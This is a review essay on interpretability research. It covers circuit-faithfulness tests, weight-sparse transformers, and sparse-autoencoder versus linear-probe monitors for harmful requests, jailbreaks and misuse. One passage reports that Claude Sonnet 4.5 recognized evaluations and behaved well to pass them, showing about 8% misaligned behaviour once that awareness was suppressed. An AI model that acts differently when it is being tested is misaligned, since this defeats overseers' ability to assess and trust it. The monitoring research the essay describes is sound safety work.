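Feature quality is about whether researchers can say when a part of a network is active. They write an explanation of a neuron, such as "active on tokens that follow a single quotation mark". A person or program uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token of some text. The researchers then run the network with the predictions in place of the real values. If the explanation is complete, the network should predict the next token as well as it did with the real values.

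This test is harder to pass than the label scoring that researchers apply to SAE latents, because it also penalizes errors of degree. For example, a neuron might have the value 1 inside a list and 2 inside a nested list. The label "inside a list" correctly identifies every token on which the neuron is active, but replacing the neuron's values with a simulated 1.5 on all of those tokens would disrupt any later computation that depends on the difference between 1 and 2.

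Tests of circuit faithfulness check whether researchers have found the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. They ablate (disable) everything outside the proposed circuit, and if the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. If they ablate only the circuit and the behaviour collapses, the circuit is necessary. Setting the ablated parts to zero is crude because later layers may rely on their usual values, so researchers often use mean ablation instead, which fixes each part at its average value over a large body of text.

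Gao would like to use a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant part with the value that part took on another random text, so the circuit has to work amid realistic variation. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a neuron is supposed to indicate only that a variable contains text, exchanging its values between any two such variables should change nothing.

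Gao admits that none of these criteria is foolproof. He says their flaws don't limit the field's progress, because every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and make them stricter over time. But a paper that passes a stricter test may describe a circuit that looks no more impressive than an earlier one, which weakens the incentive to use stricter tests. Gao wants the field to give such papers more credit.

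As with reconstruction error, it is hard to interpret a partial score on these measures. An explanation that passes a weak test may be nearly right, or it may fail the first stronger test.

### Networks that are easier to understand

Gao's main example is his own team's work at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest values in each weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others, which limited its ability to mix unrelated concepts.

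The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, the team gave every node an on/off switch. A node here is a single neuron or channel, much smaller than the attention heads that make up many earlier circuits. An automatic procedure then turned off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% on the right answer. It held each switched-off node at its average value over the training text. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted text about equally well.

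One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark the model chooses. Across the tasks, ablating only the circuit nodes severely damaged performance.

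A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, led to a more interesting test. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Longer text dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

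This is good evidence that an explanation can be tested without a rival method to beat, because the explanation implied a specific failure that could easily not have occurred. The Google DeepMind team would accept this kind of test, since the team counts a surprising prediction as a proxy task if the phenomenon matters for a larger goal. The team would probably question the setting, though. It holds projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard because their quirks may not exist in larger models.

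Gao measures progress against a well-known 2022 study of how a small model, GPT-2, works out which of two people a sentence refers to. The circuit in that study contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and didn't cover the neurons. He says the new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, while his team trained new models to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this difference in a footnote and guesses that the methods can be extended to existing models.

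That guess matters because nobody is likely to deploy a weight-sparse model. Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. The chips that run language models are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow at picking out scattered ones. The team also struggled to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. It examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented on Gao's forum summary of the paper that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

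To extend the work to existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. It then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in one four-layer model. Arora, Wu and colleagues work directly on existing dense models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents, and they use these neurons to trace circuits.

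### How well the circuits survived checking

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar two-layer models on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and these looked easy to understand. But Drori found that the circuits could misrepresent the model.

In one task, the model reads a phrase about a named child and continues with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for boys and "when" for girls, a nonsensical pairing that the model had no reason to learn. The automatic procedure still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but a method that looks for existing mechanisms should not have found a circuit for it.

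Another task involves two named children, and the correct pronoun matches the first child's gender. In the examples Drori used to find the circuit, the two children always had opposite genders, so "choose the opposite of the second child's gender" worked just as well. Drori ran the procedure 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits followed the opposite-gender rule and failed when both children had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of such cases, so it could not have been using that rule.

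A commenter suggested how this could happen. A large network has many parts whose effects partly cancel. A procedure that chooses which parts to remove can produce the desired answer by removing the right ones, even if the full network never computes it that way. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which parts outside the circuit to disable, to make the result as bad as possible. A faithful circuit should still work whatever the adversary chooses.

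Drori's results are weaker evidence against OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the disabled nodes to zero instead of to their average values. That gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism also has little force against the finding about long lists, which OpenAI's team confirmed on the complete model. The results do weaken the case for using circuit size as a measure of progress. Researchers who only try to make circuits smaller at a given loss can end up with neater but less accurate explanations. Drori discovered this by comparing circuits with the model they came from, without needing a practical application.

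*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar flaw in another tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which replaces parts of a network with a sparse imitation so that researchers can trace circuits through it. In a toy model whose true computation the researchers knew, the transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The imitation gave the same answers as the network but hid how the network had reached them.

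Neither study shows how much of a whole sparse network people can explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined this one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model for a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the rise to 0.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves a rise of 0.0085, those places account for 15%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, which is 0.85, and the pass mark is 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically,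 because a rule that applied everywhere would otherwise score 1.

They applied the test to samples of nonzero weights from four models, including OpenAI's sparse model and Drori's.

| Model | Pass on the text that produced the rule | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

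Without the new text, more than a tenth of the weights in the dense models would have seemed understandable, but almost none of their rules held up reliably on it. Sparse models did much better, which supports Gao's approach, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the best one still had no rule that passed reliably. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

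A commenter on Gao's post thought the goal was unattainable if it means that some person could answer any question about a model, because no human can hold all of its detail, as Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued. The person might only have to look up the relevant details when a question arises, but to be certain of the answer, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changed it.

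The person could settle for good arguments without certainty. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but networks often compensate when a researcher disables a part, and some attention heads work against others, so even good arguments are hard to find. The commenter asked why anyone would still call such a project ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter liked most of the research that Gao described and thought much of it was more likely to apply to future systems, but objected to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

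Gao had already conceded that full understanding may be impossible, but argued that the benefits would be large enough to justify trying. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. He thinks this would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Olah offers a better answer to the problem of detail. Programmers can reduce any program to machine instructions but don't work at that level, and he hopes circuits could play the same role for neural networks. Researchers would mostly use larger concepts, comparable to organs in anatomy, and check them against the circuits when necessary. Olah found several kinds of larger structure in image-recognition networks. He found much less in language models, where superposition is an obstacle, and he called the vision extremely speculative. This approach would still not satisfy someone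 who needs to prove that nothing dangerous is hidden in a model, the sort of guarantee Olah hopes to give eventually.

### Discoveries that nobody could plan

Olah also gives a reason not to begin with the question one cares about. People who search a network for something they expect can easily find it, because much of the computation is correlated with it. His example is an image classifier in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next combines them to detect dog heads. A linear probe on the earlier layer will detect dogs, since snouts and fur are enough to predict them. That is fine for finding pictures of dogs, but a scientist who concluded that the earlier layer represents dog heads would be wrong.

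Although his goal is safety, Olah thinks networks would be worth studying for their beauty alone. He adds that a young field with no settled methods makes better progress when researchers follow their own tastes than when they reason backwards from safety goals, because they first need a better general understanding of the subject.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made the historical case in a talk at a December 2025 workshop, where the organizers had asked for his opinion of the DeepMind team's post. In the published version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), he compares pragmatic interpretability to the Venetian glassmakers who made spectacles around 1600, whose work he does not criticize. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Venetian glass and improved the new Dutch telescope from threefold to twentyfold magnification. He showed the Venetian senators distant ships hours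 before anyone could see them unaided, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, though doing so had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

Bau thinks that AI has created a similar moment, because people now have a second example of intelligence that they can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no application. He also values practical work. His lab studies how to detect deception, and he thinks its most important work is helping people learn from AI.

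A reader objected that Galileo was not idle, because he had long been involved in the argument over whether the Earth orbits the Sun and hoped the telescope might help settle it. Bau agreed and edited the essay. The corrected story gives less support to letting researchers explore freely, but more to the view that understanding has its own tests, because Galileo had a question and the moons of Jupiter were evidence about it, whether or not they were useful to anyone.

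A commenter on the DeepMind team's post took the argument further, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how his theory would change the world before he had invented it, while considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The commenter claimed that almost nobody can identify in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful, and that researchers who require such a prediction will avoid them. Others replied that most progress comes from incremental improvements, and that curiosity about intelligence also helped create the dangers that safety researchers now face.

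The Google DeepMind team accepts that such breakthroughs can happen, but sees a choice between exploring new ideas and exploiting ones that already work. In its view, recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with one. A researcher who spends months on a hard problem may succeed or may have nothing to show for it. The two-week limit is meant to force a decision, not to end the project. Researchers can continue if they see progress, or try another approach to the same problem. If they have found no proxy task, the team advises them to extend the time only once. It allows longer periods where feedback is slow, as in the development of new architectures, which would presumably include weight-sparse transformers.

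The examples of Newton and Darwin don't refute this advice. People remember them because their curiosity paid off, and their successes don't show how many equally curious people found nothing. But two weeks is very short for basic science, and the team offers that figure as a rule of thumb from its own experience, with no evidence that it picks out the right projects.

### Exploring first and testing at the end

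Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works without such a limit and saves practical tasks for a final check. To answer a question such as what a model's "assistant" persona is, the team tries SAE latents, probes, steering and anything else that seems promising. Often, but not always, it can then turn what it learns into a practical task.

The best-known result concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shortly before its release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may have been higher. The case fits the Google DeepMind team's description of it as a model of pragmatic work,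 because the researchers solved an urgent problem with a simple method. It also fits Lindsey's account, which stresses the free exploration that he says was necessary to find such solutions.

The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploration and thinks the group has good reasons to ignore the guardrails, but it expects few of its own readers to be in the same position. The team says curiosity-driven work is harder than focused work and needs more judgment about what to pursue, so it suggests that people who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting switch to focused projects.

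*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more general complaint about how methods are selected. Interpretability methods take more effort to apply than methods that treat the model as a black box. If researchers judge both by the same results, they will keep the methods that beat the baseline rather than those that produce understanding. The Google DeepMind team partly answers this by requiring baselines only from studies that offer a new method. A study that explains a phenomenon has to confirm surprising predictions instead, and the phenomenon has to matter for safety. The team thinks few facts about today's models will matter for safety, since future models will be different. What Lindsey's team learned about Sonnet 4.5 did matter, because Anthropic needed to know about that particular model. How a small network counts brackets will matter only if larger networks count in a similar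 way.

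## Whether sparse-autoencoder features detect concepts better than linear probes

Researchers have compared SAEs with simple methods more thoroughly on concept detection than on any other task. SAEs and linear probes start from the same activations, and labelled examples give an objective score, so the two are fairly easy to compare on equal terms. The result also matters to people who mainly want to understand models, because if latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should detect a concept more reliably than one that can weight every number in the activation.

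### What a dictionary could add

An SAE computes its latents only from the activation, so some classifier given the activation could work out anything that a classifier given the latents can. The latents usually contain less information than the activation, since the SAE can't reconstruct it exactly.

An SAE can still put the information in a more convenient form, because its ReLU lets a linear probe on latents draw boundaries that a linear probe on the activation can't. For example, a concept might be present whenever the activation has a large positive or large negative value along some direction. One latent can respond to the positive values and another to the negative ones, and the probe can add the two. But a small neural network trained on the activation could learn the same rule from enough examples. Any advantage the SAE kept over that network would have to come from its inductive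 bias, meaning its tendency to produce some classifiers rather than others that fit the training examples equally well.

That preference matters most when the training data are limited or misleading. On Gemma 2 9B, the open Google model used in several of these studies, a dense probe has about 3,500 weights, so it can usually fit any labels on 100 training examples perfectly, even random ones. Penalizing large weights reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A probe that uses only 16 latents has far fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. On this reasoning, SAE probes should have the best chance of beating dense probes when labels are few, one class is rare, many labels are wrong, or the probe has to work on text from another source.

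The drawback is that a sparse probe can use only k concepts, and only ones that are in the dictionary. Suppose that harmful requests come in three equally common kinds: violence, fraud and drugs. The SAE has one latent for each, which takes the value 1 on its own kind of request and 0 on everything else. A one-latent probe that uses "violence" ranks violent requests above every harmless one, but it gives fraud and drug requests the same score as harmless ones. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is

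1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.67

A three-latent probe adds the values together, gives every harmful request a score of 1 and reaches an AUROC of 1. A dense probe can do the same without an SAE if the three concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the rest of the activation x is perpendicular to them. If the probe's weight vector w is the sum of the three directions, w·x is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one.

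Now suppose the dictionary has no latent for drugs. The best sparse probe reaches only 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.83, and more labels won't improve it. The dense probe still reaches 1 because the activation contains the drug direction.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues published the broadest comparison at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a text contains the phrase "living room" and whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at layer 20 on the last token. They built sparse probes, with k set to 16 or 128, from SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. These SAEs had dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. They repeated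 their main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five baselines that used the raw activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on only the top principal components, nearest neighbors, an ensemble of small decision trees, and a small neural network. They tried ten settings of each baseline.

Anyone who tries dozens of SAE probes and reports whichever does best on the test examples will see some improvement by luck. To avoid this, the researchers imitated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test examples. They picked the method with the highest AUROC on separate validation examples, then recorded its AUROC on the test examples. They did this once with the five baselines and again with SAE probes added. For example, if the method chosen from the baselines scored 0.91 on the test,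 and the method chosen from the larger set was an SAE probe that scored 0.90, adding SAE probes lowered the test AUROC by 0.01.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain, because a dense probe has enough data in this setting to find a good direction. They then made the tasks harder in four ways.

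| Difficulty | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful average gain from adding SAE probes at any size |
| Unequal classes | Positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | They flipped up to half of the training labels | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
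| Shifted text | Eight tasks had test text of a new kind, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

When labels are wrong or the test text differs from the training text, validation examples are a poor guide to test performance, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

The quiver test could be slightly unfair to SAEs, because each extra probe adds a chance of selecting one that did well on the validation examples by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline on the test examples, and SAE probes did worse there too. They used test scores to decide which dictionaries and values of k to include, which helped the SAEs a little.

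The paper's two lead authors were more optimistic in a post they had signed as Subhash and Josh a few months earlier. In its original title, they asked what SAE probing is good for and answered "Absolutely something!" Across more than 60 datasets, an SAE probe beat the best baseline in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When they flipped 30% of the labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets. They concluded that the probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools.

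The wins and losses were both largest when there were few examples. A method that wins a third of the time is useful only if one can predict which third, and a handful of validation examples is probably too few for that. The quiver test directly measures whether the wins can be predicted, which helps to explain why the paper reached a different conclusion from work with broadly similar probes. The evidence on wrong labels is less settled. Smith and colleagues read the paper's results as still showing an advantage for SAE probes when the labels are highly corrupted, though the average over all the datasets showed none.

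Subhash and Josh had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. In a later post, they wrote that throughout the project, SAE results had repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared once they worked equally hard on a baseline.

The shifted tasks show most clearly why a readable latent can be a bad detector. One latent appeared to represent mentions of living rooms, and by itself it detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English and inactive on the French. Its label was accurate as far as anyone had checked, but the latent tracked an English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

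Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank each probe's eight latents by relevance, based on their labels, and then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but a third task seemed to need all eight latents. These gains were much smaller than the drop between ordinary and shifted text, so most of the drop came from the latents themselves. In the earlier post, the two lead authors had attributed the problem to the dictionaries' mostly English training data. That might be fixable, but the linear probes were also trained only on English examples and did much better on translations.

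Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and tested on a smaller Gemma model, newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among the original SAEs, those with the highest L0 (the most latents active per token) made the best probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Sparser latents may be easier to interpret, but here they gave the classifier less information to use.

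A reader of the later post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, doubted that even an ideal SAE, with zero reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent, would do well in this evaluation. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a dictionary of the model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage over a linear probe. Their results are therefore only weak evidence against using SAEs for exploration.

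### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in depth, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues tested many. The task was to detect prompts in which the user intends harm, including ones that use a jailbreak. The label depended on the request, not on whether the model refused it. They used the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

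The training set contained 4,046 prompts, made up of known harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The researchers put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They also made difficult harmless examples that quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings not used in training. When jailbreaks varied in strength, they kept the stronger ones for this set.

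A dense linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 out of distribution. The researchers were surprised that such a simple method did so well on what looked like a complex judgment.

The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set, like the one-latent probe in the invented example above. Probes with about five latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and those with around 20 could fit the training prompts. The 20-latent probes were also nearly perfect on new prompts from the same sources. The team had predicted that they would do better than the dense probe out of distribution, but they did distinctly worse.

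Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were a poor match for the task. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text that Google DeepMind had formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies. They therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on it. The two approaches helped about equally, and the fine-tuned SAEs closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. Other changes, such as replacing some latents with new random ones or adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data, made no clear difference.

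Part of the remaining gap comes from information that the SAE discards. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, instead of on a few latents, is not limited by k. Its AUROC was about 0.001 lower than that of a probe on the original activations on the training prompts, and 0.002 lower on new prompts from the same sources. Out of distribution it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. The reconstructions therefore lack something that the dense probe used on unfamiliar prompts.

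The dense probe scored 0.999, so SAE probes could not have beaten it by a visible margin in this study. The study was still a fair test of whether SAEs capture an important concept, and they did badly on it. The team had also helped the dense probe by first using SAE latents to find and remove misleading patterns in the data. It is less clear why the latents failed, but the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find.

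Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. AxBench, a benchmark best known for its steering results, also found that SAEs were worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts.

### Evidence scattered through a prompt

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported results more favourable to SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

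A probe on the last token depends on the model having carried the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Bricken and colleagues instead used max-pooling, which records the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt. If a prompt mentions a dangerous pathogen near the beginning, the pooled value of the pathogen latent is high even if the latent is zero at the end.

With max-pooling, latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on Anthropic's synthetic test sets. The gap was wider on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded as base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, against 0.90 for raw activations. But on a dataset labelled "human", raw activations at the last token did slightly better. That result deserves more weight than its size suggests, because the synthetic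 datasets shared formatting quirks with the training data, and a real filter has to handle what people write. Bricken and colleagues suspected that max-pooling had caused overfitting, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

The comparison also put raw activations at a disadvantage because the researchers max-pooled them as well as the latents, taking the highest value of each number across all the tokens. A latent's highest value is meaningful because each latent stands for roughly one thing, but a single number in an activation usually doesn't. The highest values of an activation's thousands of numbers also come from different tokens, so together they don't form an activation that the model computed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way works poorly.

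They tested a better baseline called an attention probe. It learns two directions, q and v, and scores a prompt with activations x₁, x₂, … as

score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …, where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (exp(q·x₁) + exp(q·x₂) + …)

The direction v measures the concept at each token, and q sets how much weight each token gets. In a three-token prompt where v·x is 0, 5 and 1 and q·x is 0, 4 and 0, the middle token gets about 96% of the weight and the score is about 4.8. A plain average of v·x would be 2.

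Kantamneni and colleagues first compared last-token SAE probes with last-token baselines on a random selection of their datasets, and the SAE probes won on 2.2% of them. With max-pooled latents the figure rose to 19.6%, which seemed to support Anthropic's result. They then added attention probes to the baselines and used validation examples to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of each method, and the figure fell to 8.7%.

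This is a good reply to the claim that latents have a general advantage when evidence is scattered. It doesn't refute the result on translated and encoded prompts, because the team had no access to Anthropic's data and ran this comparison under ordinary conditions. Neither study compared attention probes with max-pooled latents on text that differed sharply from the training examples. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

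In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found a similar advantage for pooled latents on a much larger model, GPT-4o, using an SAE with 512,000 latents. They tested detection of harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat linear probes on the last token. The exception was sentiment with few labels, where the last token seems to hold most of the relevant information and pooling mostly adds noise. With plenty of training data, ten latents were enough for a competitive harassment probe.

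The same study also tested a "prompted probe," which needs no SAE. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the combined text. The question presumably prompts the model to gather the relevant information in one place. The prompted probe did best when labels were scarce and about as well as SAE probes when they were plentiful. It also held up better when trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on isolated passages. In four such comparisons, SAE probes transferred worse than plain last-token probes twice, and prompted probes never did. Prompted probes need extra computation because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached.

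Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when labels are plentiful but there is no computing power to spare while the monitor runs. They did not test attention probes, which also suit that situation and don't require training an SAE on 136 billion tokens. They also left out fine-tuning, though they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned model roughly matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

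### A case in which SAE probes won

The strongest evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial project described in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before further processing. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train the detector on real messages, so it used artificial ones written by a language model. The detector then had to work on real messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in length and format.

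Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and trained one set of classifiers on the raw activations at a middle layer and another on the latents of an SAE with 32,768 latents. It also tried attention probes, which it tuned extensively. The main measure was recall, the share of personal details that the detector finds. On Rakuten's real messages, the SAE probes had higher recall than the raw-activation and attention probes, and their scores fell much less between artificial and real data. They also generally did better when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

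This is Goodfire's account of its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the test on Rakuten's messages. The best SAE probe used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a linear classifier. The baseline from outside interpretability was a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE probes at finding a detail's exact boundaries and beat them when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues that a company can add new probes for other purposes at almost no extra cost, while a fine-tuned model needs further training or a second model beside it.

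Still, sparse-autoencoder probes beat other probes on a commercial task, as the argument from inductive bias predicts. Goodfire offers several possible reasons why its result differs from those of earlier studies. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in those studies. Its dictionary had eight latents per activation dimension instead of the more usual 32, which may keep latents more general. Its probes judged each token separately instead of a whole prompt. The task also involved a lot of Japanese, which the underlying model does not officially support.

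The SAE's training data may matter as much as any of these. Goodfire trained its SAE on a mixture that included Japanese text, and Bricken and colleagues added extra biology text to theirs. The Gemma Scope SAEs that failed on French were trained mostly on English text, and DeepMind's SAEs did better after some training on chat data. An SAE probe can transfer well only if the SAE contains concepts that span both kinds of text, and a general-purpose SAE may not.

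### Newer dictionaries

The 113 datasets have become a standard test for new kinds of dictionary, and two results from 2026 show little improvement. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new training objective with the usual one on a pair of SAEs for a small model, matched for sparsity and reconstruction. The new objective did not improve probes with one, two or five latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) designed dictionaries to come out similar when trained from different random starts. With one or five latents, these scored close to the strongest SAEs and were best in several settings. That was enough to show that consistency had not hurt performance, which was the purpose of the test. It does not bring dictionaries any closer to dense probes.

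Accurate sparse probing is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned a latent for the concept being probed, such as sentiment. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze core parts of an SAE at random values throughout training, and sparse probing accuracy remained strong. The paper explains that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance, and the procedure for choosing the top k will find them.

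Dense probes have also outperformed SAE latents outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a model that processes physics data instead of text. A linear probe on all 256 numbers in the model's activation predicted the error in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no individual latent passed the researchers' tests for that task. The researchers didn't count this as a failure, because they use probes to measure how well a quantity can be predicted and SAEs to isolate parts that a person can name and test.

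### Probes as working monitors

For detecting a concept from labelled examples, the better first choice is a probe on the activations that uses attention or a similar method to combine tokens. SAE latents are worth trying when the training data is artificial or badly labelled, or when a suitable dictionary already exists. AI companies have put much more effort into probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes that now help to detect misuse in the public version of Gemini. Engels had earlier co-led the study of 113 datasets, and several of his co-authors had worked on the harmful-intent study.

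The team concentrated on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are difficult to separate from legitimate security work. A second language model can check every prompt, but this might double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes. The team's best probes had about the same error rate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the team used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combined error rate was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

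These probes are more complex than plain linear probes because simple designs failed on very long prompts. If a probe averages its score over 10,000 tokens and only ten of them score 5 while the rest score 0, the result is 0.005. Attention probes instead raised too many false alarms on long prompts. The team's new designs pass each activation through a small neural network, then use the highest score at any token or in any short stretch of tokens. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but it would have taken more than ten times the resources. The team compared activation probes with prompted language models and did not include SAE probes.

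*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, detected harmful content with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper concludes that the model stores this information in a linearly separable form. However, its probes had 12.6 million parameters, thousands of times more than a linear probe on the same activations needs, so the scores show that the information is present but not that a linear probe could extract it.

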